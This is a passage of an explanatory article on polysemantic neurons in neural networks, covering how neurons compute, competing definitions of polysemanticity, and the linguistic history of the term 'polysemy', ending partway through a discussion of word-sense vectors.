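# Polysemantic neurons in neural networks: definition, examples and the linguistic origin of the term

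## What a neuron is and what makes one polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron is a single unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual example is a unit of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The adjective comes from linguistics, where it describes words with more than one meaning. Such neurons are an obstacle in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The most direct way to explain a network would be to list what each neuron stands for, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't stand for any single thing.

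### What a neuron computes

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which feeds the next layer. The first list describes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last gives the answer, such as the probability that the picture contains a dog. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one of the numbers in its output list.

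Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. A neuron receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below, with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then applies an activation function to the sum. In this example the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron receives the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its output is 0.

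Most networks also add a constant, the bias, before applying the activation function. With inputs x, weights w, bias b and activation function σ, the neuron computes σ(w·x + b). Under ReLU, the bias works as a threshold. For example, a bias of −0.5 keeps the output at zero until the weighted inputs add up to more than 0.5. The output is the neuron's activation for that input, and researchers say that the neuron "fires" when its activation is high. How high it must be is a matter of convention. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) counts any activation clearly different from zero as firing. ReLU has a sharp cut-off at zero, while functions such as the sigmoid rise gradually and have no natural cut-off. Training sets the weights and biases automatically, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a given neuron does.

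Many image networks slide one small set of weights across the whole picture and compute the sum at every position, producing a grid of activations called a channel. Some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, and others use the word only for one position in the grid. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on how to picture what a network responds to, distinguishes the two but takes most of its images from whole channels. People who write about polysemantic neurons normally mean the channel.

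A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at each token. The neurons are grouped in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each block takes a vector h that describes the current token and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each row of W₁ and its entry in b₁ are the weights and bias of one neuron. W₂ then combines the activations into a vector for the next part of the model.

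To find out what 0.666 means, researchers run thousands of images or passages through the network, record one neuron's activation for each, and look at the inputs that activated it most, called its top-activating examples. If they all show snow, the researchers call it a snow neuron. They can also start from random noise and have a computer alter the image step by step until the neuron fires strongly, a technique called feature visualization. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group then at OpenAI, argues that the methods support each other. Everything in the artificial image is there because it raised the activation, which establishes a causal link, while real examples show how the neuron behaves in practice and may reveal a second kind of trigger. The real examples matter here because optimization alone tends to produce one extreme picture, and a researcher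 who saw only that picture could miss half of what the neuron responds to.

### Pure, multifaceted and polysemantic

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines "polysemantic" in terms of features. A feature is a scalar function of the input, meaning that it assigns one number to each input. Olah and colleagues treat a network's features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others. A feature is pure if it responds to only one latent variable, and polysemantic if it responds to "multiple unrelated latent variables". A latent variable is a property of the scene that varies from case to case and that the pixels show only indirectly, such as whether there is a cat or which way a dog is facing.

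An invented neuron illustrates the problem. It computes max(0, c + v − 0.5), where c is the evidence for a cat face and v is the evidence for the front of a car, both from the layer below. Both weights are one, the bias is −0.5 and the activation function is a ReLU. The table gives the activations of this neuron and a second invented neuron in the same layer for three pictures.

| Cat evidence c | Car evidence v | max(0, c + v − 0.5) | max(0, c + 0.25v) |
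|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A strong cat, a strong car, and a weak cat beside a weak car all produce 1.5 in the first neuron, so its activation alone cannot identify the picture. The second neuron also responds to both cats and cars, but in different proportions, so the two activations together can. Four thirds of the second activation, minus one third of the first, minus one sixth, equals c in all three rows (2, 0 and 1). This layer therefore contains a direction that responds only to cats, although neither of its neurons does. Because the layer has as many neurons as features, its neurons are polysemantic without superposition, which is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. Superposition is therefore one proposed cause of polysemantic neurons, not another name for them.

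Even if a layer still holds the information, polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues want to read these connections, and they think this is often possible where each neuron has a single meaning. For example, a positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector makes sense because curves are evidence of circles. But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight has to serve for all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. The network might rely on only three of these pairs while something else cancels the side effects of the other 22, but you can't tell that from the weight. Olah and colleagues conclude that nobody can consider the 25 connections individually. Adding a third such neuron in the next layer would raise the number of possible routes to 125.

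A neuron can respond to very different-looking inputs without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. Over three layers, the network keeps a separate pathway for each orientation, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later unit then takes input from both. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar neuron that responds to several kinds of ball. Olah and colleagues call any feature that responds to several cases "multifaceted". Polysemantic features are the special case in which the facets are unrelated. The dog-head unit is not polysemantic, because both poses show a dog head.

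The arithmetic is the same whether the features are related or unrelated. If c and v in the example stood for "left-facing dog head" and "right-facing dog head", the formula, the table and the ambiguity would not change. (The real dog-head circuit is more complicated because its pathways suppress each other.) The effect on later layers does not separate the two cases either. Merging the poses does not impair a later neuron that detects dogs, whereas merging cats with cars does impair one that detects cats. But merging the poses would be just as harmful to a later neuron that detects which way the dog is facing. The distinction therefore depends entirely on the word "unrelated", which is not a mathematical term.

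### What the definition leaves open

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, calls a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and if interventions on those activations change the model's behaviour with respect to both. This current definition is stricter than earlier ones because it requires interventions, but looser because it says "distinct" instead of "unrelated". Taken literally, it would include the dog-head unit, since a left-facing head and a right-facing head are distinct. Barez and colleagues presumably do not intend that, since their informal description refers to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective".

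Someone or something has to judge whether a neuron's triggers are unrelated. In *Zoom In* the researchers judged by eye. They report that feature visualization of the cat-and-car neuron shows cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that these share. Inspecting neurons this way is slow, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of them, so other researchers have automated the judgment. In *NeuronScope* (2026), language models break a neuron's triggers into short descriptions, and a clustering step groups descriptions with similar meanings. One neuron in the fifth layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced several well-separated clusters. This is useful evidence that its triggers vary, but whether two clusters are unrelated or only different still depends on how far apart somebody decides they must be.

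In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) rank neurons by activation for each label in a dataset, keep the top 30%, and count a neuron as polysemantic if it makes the list for more than one label. For IMDB, a set of film reviews with two labels, more than 60% of the listed neurons in the language model GPT-2 overlapped. This is a much weaker notion of polysemanticity than the one in *Zoom In*. Two lists drawn at random would already share about 30% of their members, and a neuron that responded to film reviews in general, a single coherent concept, would appear on both. Haider and colleagues also use "neuron" for any component of the vector that one layer of the model passes to the next. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out individual components of the main vector running through such a model, whereas the activation function inside an MLP acts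 on each neuron separately. There is therefore less reason to expect each component of that vector to represent one concept.

Even a careful judge may misclassify a neuron by sorting its examples by the wrong property. The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A neuron that fires on both uses looks polysemantic if its examples are sorted by meaning, but monosemantic (responsive to one feature only) if they are sorted by spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests how common such neurons are in GPT-2. It first identifies neurons that detect a particular word form, then separately measures whether they distinguish the word's senses. It classifies 67.3% of these detectors as insensitive to sense and only 0.1% as selective for one sense. Some neurons that automatic measures report as mixing unrelated meanings may therefore be responding to a single word.

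Another choice is how much of a neuron's activity to count. Top-activating examples are, by definition, extreme cases. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much such cases matter in ResNet-50, another image network. They set one neuron at a time to zero, recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images, and calculated what share of the total effect came from the images that activated the neuron most. The top 15 images, the only ones that one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.258% of the effect on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.522%, and the top tenth of all images for 31.42%. An image at the very top has eight or nine times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the neuron's effect comes from other images.

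A neuron may respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A researcher who looked only at the fifteen images that activate it most would label it a snow neuron, but Oikarinen and Weng give it two distinct roles. The two may still be related, for example through pictures of sled dogs. Two other works from the same year also suggest that lower activations matter. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking a neuron's highest activations changes the network's predictions about as much as masking lower ranges, and *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) uses examples from the middle of the range to expose concepts that a network has entangled.

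The range of a neuron's activations may also help resolve the ambiguity. Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations for one label tend to form a bell-shaped curve, and that in strongly responding neurons the curves for different labels overlap only a little, at least in the later layers. If cats always produced activations near 1 and cars activations near 4, we could tell from the activation which was present, unlike with the 1.5 in the invented example. When the researchers suppressed only the range for one label instead of the whole neuron, the damage to other labels fell by up to 25 percentage points. Their labels are broad categories such as business or sport, so it is unclear whether narrower concepts also separate.

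If the whole range of activations counts, however, hardly any neurons would be monosemantic, because most respond a little to a great many things. A weak activation can also be a response to a poor instance of the same thing. For example, the images that moderately activate InceptionV1's curve detectors are mostly imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. Barez and colleagues require both activations to be "large", which excludes the faintest responses but leaves the researcher to choose the threshold.

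A neuron's meaning could lie in its effect on the output as much as in what triggers it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a language model feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model produces text about war. The triggers and effects fit a single concept, because the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". An observer who listed the triggers and effects separately might count two unrelated concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared trigger-based and effect-based descriptions for thousands of features, including 2,560 neurons of a Llama model. Trigger-based descriptions were better at predicting what activates a feature and generally worse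 at predicting what it does, often by a wide margin.

The 2020 and 2026 definitions can classify the same neuron differently. One example would be a neuron that fires for both cats and cars, in a network whose later layers use it only to identify cats. Olah and colleagues would call it polysemantic because it responds to both, but Barez and colleagues would not, because interfering with it would not change how the network handles cars. The later definition better reflects what the network computes, but it is much harder to apply, since no set of top-activating examples can show that a neuron meets it.

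A neuron may also seem to mix unrelated things because people lack the concept that unites them. Someone who had never formed the concept of a mammal would see a detector for whales and bats as an odd mixture. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people are often in this position when they study machines. They cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may have rested on a pattern that human players had not thought of. They also describe work in which researchers extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. They think familiar labels can mislead too. OpenAI researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and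 colleagues would prefer a new word, as a reminder that what the unit tracks only partly overlaps with what people call sentiment. Barez and colleagues accept the general point and do not require that a concept have a natural human description.

*Zoom In* describes a small example of such a correction. Some units in InceptionV1 confused the researchers at first. They turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, a single simple property that had no ready name. Detecting it helps the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

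If any set of triggers may count as one machine concept, then "cat face, cat leg or car front" is a concept too, and no neuron is ever polysemantic. Barez and colleagues avoid this by requiring a concept to be a distinct and reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts. A researcher can then check whether the network handles the supposed parts separately anywhere else, rather than rely on intuition alone. InceptionV1 does handle cars separately in an earlier layer, where a unit responds only to cars, before it spreads that information over units that mostly respond to dogs.

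## Polysemy and homonymy in linguistics

In linguistics, a word is polysemous when it has several related senses, while homonymy occurs when unrelated meanings happen to share a word form. Haber and Poesio's *Polysemy* (2024), a survey of work in linguistics, psychology and computing, illustrates polysemy with "mouth", which can belong to a face or a river. The usual example of homonymy is "bank", whose financial and riverside meanings have no obvious connection. Nobody has found a test that reliably distinguishes polysemy from homonymy.

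### Who coined "polysemy"

The word "polysemy" comes from the Greek *polús*, "many", and *sêma*, "sign". The Greeks already had an adjective, *polusémos*, "having many senses", which the Church Fathers Clement of Alexandria and Basil the Great used of Scripture. Michel Bréal, the linguist who established the study of meaning as a field in France, proposed the noun "polysémie" in an 1887 review of a book by his colleague Arsène Darmesteter. He wrote that nobody had yet named the ability of words to show so many faces. Douay (2014), in *Maitriser la polysemie des mots, en France, entre 1730 et 1835*, dates the noun to 1897, ten years after the review, and attributes it to Bréal's *Essai de sémantique*. Two standard French dictionaries also give 1897, and the historian of linguistics Brigitte Nerlich also credits Bréal.

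Courbon (2020), in *Aux origines de la notion de polysémie en français*, lists about thirty works that credit Bréal with inventing the term and argues that they are all wrong. The orientalist Joseph Halévy had used it in print in 1876, when he called polysemy one of the most striking peculiarities of the Assyro-Babylonian writing system, cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia. In a paper read in 1878 and published in 1883, he described a cuneiform sign as *polysème* because it stood for several words and therefore had several meanings. One of his later examples is a sign that could mean "day", "sun" or "brightness", each with its own spoken word.

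Halévy's controversial theory, as his opponent Oppert summarised it in *Études sumériennes* (1875), was that Sumerian was not a language but an ideographic way of writing Assyrian. In such a script, a picture of an object can also stand for whatever that object brings to mind, so Halévy took the many meanings of each sign as support for his theory. Oppert thought Halévy had failed completely, and Assyriologists today regard Sumerian as a real language.

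Courbon (2015), in *Sur l'histoire du terme polysémie*, considers it quite likely that Bréal took the word from Halévy but admits that no document proves it. The two men belonged to the same learned societies in Paris. Between 1870 and 1890, Halévy gave at least 37 papers to one of them, the Académie des inscriptions, where Bréal was a member from 1875. In the examples found so far, Halévy used the word first.

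However, they do not make Halévy the author of the modern concept. He used polysemy to mean that a written sign stands for several different words, which Courbon considers closer to synonymy. Linguists adopted Bréal's version, in which polysemy is a property of a single word. The observation that a word can have several senses is much older. Seventeenth-century French dictionaries already used the phrase "a plusieurs sens" (has several senses), and Aristotle had distinguished homonyms that arise by chance from "rational" ones.

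The English adjective "polysemous" is older than the French noun. Courbon found it in Cardinal Wiseman's 1853 essay on gesture in Italy, which describes a Neapolitan who utters the "monosyllabic but polysemous exclamation" *Eh!*, whose meaning depends on how he says it. "Polysemic" is a variant, and Haber and Poesio use the two interchangeably. "Polysemantic" is built on "semantic". Courbon traces its French counterpart, *polysémantique*, and the opposite, *monosémantique*, back to at least the middle of the twentieth century. His example comes from Marcel Cohen's 1958 history of writing, which applies *polysémantique* to Chinese characters, including one that originally represented a muscle or tendon and now means "force". When a word has only one meaning, linguists usually speak of monosemy.

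### How a word gains senses

Bréal's central observation was that a word keeps its old sense when it gains a new one. The word seems to multiply into copies that look the same but differ in value. The French *clef* ("key") was a term in the mechanical trades before musicians adopted it, and both groups still use it. *Racine* ("root") spread from farming to mathematics and linguistics, but people continued to use it for plants. Bréal thought words acquire many senses because people have many occupations.

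Bréal also described a less obvious way for a word to gain a meaning, through the shortening of a familiar phrase. French speakers shortened *bateau à vapeur*, "steamboat", to *vapeur*, so a word for steam came to mean a ship as well. As Courbon explains, Bréal thought the phrase had become so familiar that one part of it was enough to convey the meaning of the whole. He did not think that anyone had extended the idea of steam to cover ships.

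Linguists now usually sort related senses by the kind of link between them. The "mouth" of a river is a metaphor, which applies a word to a different thing because the two are alike. The senses of "school" are linked by metonymy, which extends a word from one aspect of a thing to another. The word can refer to a building with a brown facade, an administration that bans certain shoes or a team that wins a play-off. Some of these links are regular, meaning that other words have the same pair of senses. "Chicken" and "lamb", for example, each name an animal and its meat. Haber and Poesio cite a study by Srinivasan and Rabagliati that found 27 English patterns of this kind in 14 other languages, which suggests that they are not quirks of English.

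Bréal argued that words can accumulate senses in this way without causing constant misunderstanding. The surrounding words, the time and place, and the speaker's identity leave a word with only one sense each time it is used, for the listener as well as the speaker. Warren Weaver made a similar point about machine translation in 1949. He wrote that someone reading a book through a hole one word wide cannot tell what each word means, but can if the hole is widened to show enough words on either side.

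The exceptions are often deliberate. Douay gives one from Molière's *Le Mariage forcé*, in which a learned doctor asks Sganarelle which *langue* he wants to use. The word means both "language" and "tongue", and Sganarelle replies that he will use the one in his mouth.

### Tests for relatedness

Readers can use context to choose between unrelated meanings just as well as between related ones. They understand "match" as a stick for lighting fires in "the match burned the carpet" and as a game in "the match went into overtime." The absence of confusion therefore doesn't show whether a word is polysemous or homonymous.

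Polysemy is more common than homonymy. Haber and Poesio cite one estimate that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous, and some linguists would extend that to practically every noun, verb and adjective. The corresponding estimate for homonymy is about 4%. A word can also show both. "Bass" has three related meanings, a low singing voice, a singer who has that voice and a kind of guitar, and it also names a fish, which is unrelated to them. Haber and Poesio therefore apply the two labels to pairs of meanings rather than to whole words.

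Historical origin doesn't always settle whether two meanings are polysemous or homonymous, although it looks like the most objective test. Meanings that go back to one older word are senses of it, and meanings that go back to two are homonyms, but the records are often unclear and there is no agreed point at which to stop looking. For example, the financial "bank" reached English through French from the Italian for a bench or counter, while the riverside "bank" probably came from Scandinavian, which makes them homonyms. Further back, both descend from closely related Germanic words, so an etymologist who traced them that far could reclassify this textbook case of homonymy as polysemy.

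A word's origin can also conflict with what speakers perceive. The Latin *examen* meant both a swarm of bees and an examination. Bréal derived both meanings from the verb *exigere*, which could mean "to drive out" or "to weigh", but you cannot see the connection unless you know the verb. Bréal called this "false polysemy". According to Courbon, later structural linguists generally classed such cases as homonyms.

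The alternative is to ask speakers whether two meanings feel related. This measures something about the language as people know it now, but answers vary with the person and the context. Speakers also sometimes invent a connection that never existed, which linguists call folk etymology. Many English speakers think an ear of corn is named after the ear on the head, although the two go back to different Old English words. "Ear" is therefore homonymous by etymology but polysemous by these speakers' judgment.

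A third, grammatical test applies two phrases that need different meanings to a single occurrence of the word, to see whether the sentence sounds natural. Linguists call this construction co-predication. "The book was interesting and weighed a ton" sounds natural, even though "interesting" describes the contents and "weighed a ton" describes the physical object. "The match left a burn mark and ended without a winner" sounds like a joke, known as a zeugma. The idea is that related senses can share a word in this way but unrelated meanings cannot.

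The same pair of senses can pass the test in one sentence and fail it in another, so the result depends partly on how well the sentence is written. "They took the door off its hinges and walked through it" is odd, because you remove a panel but walk through an opening. "The door was smashed in so often that it had to be bricked up" uses the same two senses and sounds natural. Similarly, "Mary fed and enjoyed the lamb" is bad, but "Mary had fed the lamb herself and so could not enjoy it at dinner" is acceptable. Haber and Poesio also report experiments by Murphy in which people preferred sentences that mention the concrete sense before the abstract one.

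Translations can also help distinguish homonymy from polysemy. One hypothesis is that unrelated meanings of a word never share a translation, unless another language happens to have the same homonym. Habibi, Hauer and Kondrak counted two senses as related if either Spanish or Indonesian had one word for both, and identified homonyms with 77.4% accuracy. The method is useful for sorting a large dictionary, but it can fail when a language uses different words for closely related senses. Spanish, for instance, has *pez* for a live fish and *pescado* for fish as food.

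### A spectrum of relatedness

Haber and Poesio conclude that the tests fail partly because there is no sharp boundary. Polysemous senses range from nearly identical to as unrelated as homonyms. Their most direct evidence is nearly 18,000 ratings that they collected. Some people read two sentences that used the same word, such as one in which a newspaper fires its editor and one in which a newspaper gets wet in the rain, and rated how similar the word's meanings were. Others read a single sentence that joined the two and rated how acceptable it was. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

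| Uses compared | Similarity of meaning | Acceptability of the joined sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Different senses (polysemy) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Different meanings (homonymy) | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The evidence for a spectrum is the spread of the individual ratings, since the averages alone would also fit three separate classes. People used the whole scale, judging some polysemous pairs practically identical, others about as different as homonyms, and many in between. The ratings also show why the grammatical test is so unreliable. Joined sentences with homonyms averaged 0.41, far from zero, and even those that repeated the same sense fell well short of 1.

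Trott and Bergen found a similar ordering with different materials. They asked 77 people to rate 112 ambiguous words on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 4 for two uses in the same sense, 2 for different polysemous senses and 0 for homonyms, and ratings varied much more for polysemous senses than for homonyms. Polysemous pairs tend to score low in Trott and Bergen's data, with some higher exceptions, but high in Haber and Poesio's, with some lower exceptions.

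Haber and Poesio suggest that word order is responsible. Trott and Bergen usually put the clarifying word first, as in "fruit bat", so readers had already settled on a sense when they reached the ambiguous word. In the other study the ambiguous word came first, and readers could leave its sense open. If that is right, the place of a pair of senses on the spectrum depends on the sentences in which people encounter them.

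Reading experiments suggest that people can delay choosing between a word's senses. Frazier and Rayner tracked eye movements over sentences such as "Of course the pitcher pleased Mary", which continued with either elegant design or curve balls. Readers who had pictured a jug had to revise when they reached the curve balls, and such sentences took longer to read. Sentences about a newspaper that "was destroyed", either by lying in the rain or by bad management of its advertising, caused no such delay. Readers apparently started with what the two senses of "newspaper" have in common and filled in the rest later, which they could not do with "pitcher" because its two meanings have no common part.

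Klein and Murphy concluded the opposite, that people store the senses of a polysemous word as separately as the meanings of a homonym. They had people memorise phrases such as "shredded paper" and later asked whether they had seen the word "paper". People recognised it 79% of the time in the same phrase, 64% in a new phrase with the same sense, and 56% in a phrase with a different sense, such as "liberal paper". But Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero found that some of the supposedly polysemous words in these experiments were homonyms. They repeated the work with words chosen by how much their senses overlap. When both phrases used a word's most common sense, the first phrase sped up responses to homonyms and metaphors but not to metonymies such as "rabbit" for the animal and its meat.

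In another experiment, Klepousniotou showed people a sentence that suggested one meaning of a word, then the word itself, and timed how quickly they recognised it as English. They were slowest with homonyms, faster with metaphorical polysemy and fastest with metonymy. Metonymies also differ among themselves. Schumacher recorded the brain activity of German speakers and found signs of extra processing for sentences in which someone "drank the cup", but not for those in which someone fastened a magic potion to his belt. These experiments rule out a simple split in which all related senses behave alike, but because they compare only a few categories, they cannot show a continuous scale by themselves.

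Language models provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Early models such as ELMo and BERT convert each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the sentence around it. If senses were discrete, these lists should fall into separate clusters. Ethayarajh concluded in 2019 that such models do not seem to encode a fixed number of senses and instead represent each occurrence in its own way. A year later Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher found no clear gaps between the senses of a word in BERT. They also found that the numbers reflect sentiment and syntax as well as meaning, and Mickus and colleagues showed that the numbers also depend on the word's position in the sentence. The lack of clear gaps may therefore have causes other than meaning.

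The boundary between several related senses and one general sense is also unclear. "Run" can describe a man, water, a nose or a coffee machine, and Peter Gilliver counted 645 meanings of the word when he revised its entry for the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The linguist Ray Jackendoff and the philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed for years about "keep", as in "keep the change" and "keep the crowd happy". Jackendoff thought it must be polysemous, while Fodor thought it had one meaning that only seemed to vary with context.

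Anyone who compiles a list of word senses has to decide how finely to divide them. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that researchers have long used to label the senses of words in texts, makes very fine distinctions. It lists nine noun senses of "bass" without marking which are related. When people label texts with WordNet senses, they agree only 67% to 78% of the time. With broader groups of verb senses, agreement often reaches 90% or more. Higher agreement makes the broader groups more practical, but it is not evidence that the senses in each group are a single sense.

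## How the word came to be used of neurons, and how well it fits

Long before anyone called such a unit polysemantic, researchers knew that one unit of a network can respond to several things. The earliest known use of "polysemantic" to describe neurons is from March 2018. By then computer scientists and neuroscientists had several terms for related ideas, but none means quite the same thing.

### Earlier terms

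In the early 1980s the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that neural networks should use distributed representations. In a local representation each unit stands for one entity, so a network that represents eight animals needs eight units. In a distributed representation each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. Three units that can each be on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, enough for all eight animals.

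"Distributed" describes how a network represents an entity, and the units of a distributed representation can still have one meaning each. Suppose three units stand for "has fur", "can fly" and "lives in water". A bat switches on the first two, and an otter the first and third. The fur unit helps to represent both animals, but it always means fur. With randomly assigned patterns, the same unit might respond to the bat, the trout and the hen, and that mix of responses would make it polysemantic.

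The opposite extreme is what neuroscientists call a "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only when you see or think of your grandmother. Such a cell would be monosemantic, but the term also suggests that the brain recognises her by means of this one cell. InceptionV1's curve detectors are monosemantic in the sense that they respond only to curves, but recognising a particular object doesn't depend on any one of them, since wheels, faces and cups all have curves. You can therefore reject the idea of grandmother cells and still expect most neurons to have a single meaning.

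Neuroscientists say a neuron has "mixed selectivity" when its activity depends on more than one variable of a task. A neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex might respond both to the picture the monkey has just seen and to what it has to do next. The variables can be related, and the term also covers neurons that respond only to a combination. For example, if the invented cat-and-car neuron from the first section had a bias of −3 instead of −0.5, it would compute max(0, c + v − 3). Cat evidence of 2 or car evidence of 2 alone would give 0, but the two together would give 1. As long as neither kind of evidence exceeded 3, the neuron would respond only to a cat and a car together, so it would have mixed selectivity but only one kind of trigger.

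The closest earlier term is "multifaceted", which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune applied to neurons in image networks in 2016. They wanted feature visualization to produce more than one picture per neuron, so they sorted the images that activated a neuron into groups of similar images and started a separate optimization from each group. Unlike "polysemantic", "multifaceted" also covers neurons such as the dog-head unit, whose facets belong to one idea.

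### From "strange mixtures" to "polysemantic"

In November 2017 such neurons still had no specific name. *Feature Visualization* describes several neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". One of them, unit 55 in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. The paper suggests that neurons may not be the right "semantic units" for understanding a network.

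Four months later, on 6 March 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, wrote of "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture of ideas such as "cat" and "car". They used a hyphen and quotation marks, as people often do with a word they expect to be unfamiliar. One of the article's ways of showing people what a network detects is the "semantic dictionary", which pairs each neuron's activation with a feature visualization of that neuron. This works only if a neuron means roughly the same thing from one image to the next, and a cat-and-car neuron does not. The article suggests that the dictionary could show several different pictures for such a neuron, or have entries for combinations of neurons that separate the meanings better.

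No earlier use has been found. However, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* refers readers to a guided tour of the network's neurons that Olah had posted on Twitter, and the word could have appeared there first.

The term did not catch on immediately, even within the same group. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wrote of "multi-use" features, although four of the five had also worked on the 2018 article. They were comparing what leads InceptionV1 to classify an image as "grey whale" or as "great white shark". One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale. A small ball changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Over thousands of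 images, pasted objects chosen in this way produced the intended misclassification about two times in five.

A multi-use feature differs slightly from a polysemantic one. Carter and colleagues define it as a detector that responds to very different concepts that look alike. For example, a baseball and a shark's mouth share a pattern of red or pink against white, so the detector may be responding to that pattern and have only one visual meaning. Olah and colleagues explicitly reject this kind of explanation for the cat-and-car neuron.

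On 21 October 2019, Olah gave the keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. His title was "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks", and the essay *Zoom In* acknowledges the talk as an earlier presentation of its ideas. He may well have used the word there, but we can't tell from the title alone. By the time the essay appeared, on 10 March 2020, "polysemantic" had lost its hyphen and had an entry in the glossary.

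The essay also used the noun "polysemanticity", but its glossary defined only the adjective. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk, Olah (2020) defined the noun as what happens "when a neuron responds to multiple, unrelated features". He listed it among the open problems of the field, asking how widespread it is, why it forms and whether anyone could detect it without a person inspecting the neuron. He also described such neurons as responding to "surprising mixtures". Calling the features "unrelated" makes a claim about the features themselves, which is harder to establish than "surprising" or the "strange" of 2017, since those words describe the observer's reaction.

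None of these texts explains where the word came from. The glossary of *Zoom In* credits another term, "circuit motif", to systems biology, but gives no source for "polysemantic". The linguistic origin is therefore an inference from the word itself, though a reasonable one, because linguists had used the word for decades. But Olah and his co-authors could also have coined it themselves by adding "poly-" to "semantic", since in 2018 they were already writing about "semantic dictionaries", "semantic arithmetic" and "semantically meaningful" neurons. Even then, the word would come indirectly from linguistics, since "semantic" is itself a linguist's term.

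### Word senses as sums of vectors

Another group of researchers had meanwhile found several meanings packed into one object inside a language system, and they were studying polysemy in the ordinary sense. Many language systems represent each word by a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that a computer learns from the words that appear near it. In older systems such as word2vec and GloVe, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so an ambiguous word has to fit all its senses into one list. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the result is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have had separately. Their example is "tie", which can be an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act:

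v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

Here tie₁, tie₂ and tie₃ are vectors for the separate senses, and the α's are nonnegative weights. To define the sense vectors, Arora and colleagues imagine replacing each "tie" in the texts with a label for its sense, then training a vector for each label. They prove that for a word with two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, the weights are approximately f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂). If a word has its first sense in three quarters of its uses, its vector is about 0.75 times the first sense vector plus 0.25 times the second.

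The proof relies on a simplified model of how people produce text. A short passage has a topic, represented by a vector c, and the probability of each word w appearing in it is proportional to exp(c·v_w), so words whose vectors point the same way as the topic are more likely. Under this model, a single linear transformation converts the average vector of the words around w into the vector of w. If three quarters of the passages containing "tie" are about clothes and the rest are about sport, the average over all of them is 0.75 times the clothing average plus 0.25 times the sport average. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" combines its clothing and sport vectors in the same proportions.

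Real text does not follow this model exactly, so Arora and colleagues tested the prediction in two ways. They first picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word, and trained vectors for the invented words. With ten pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

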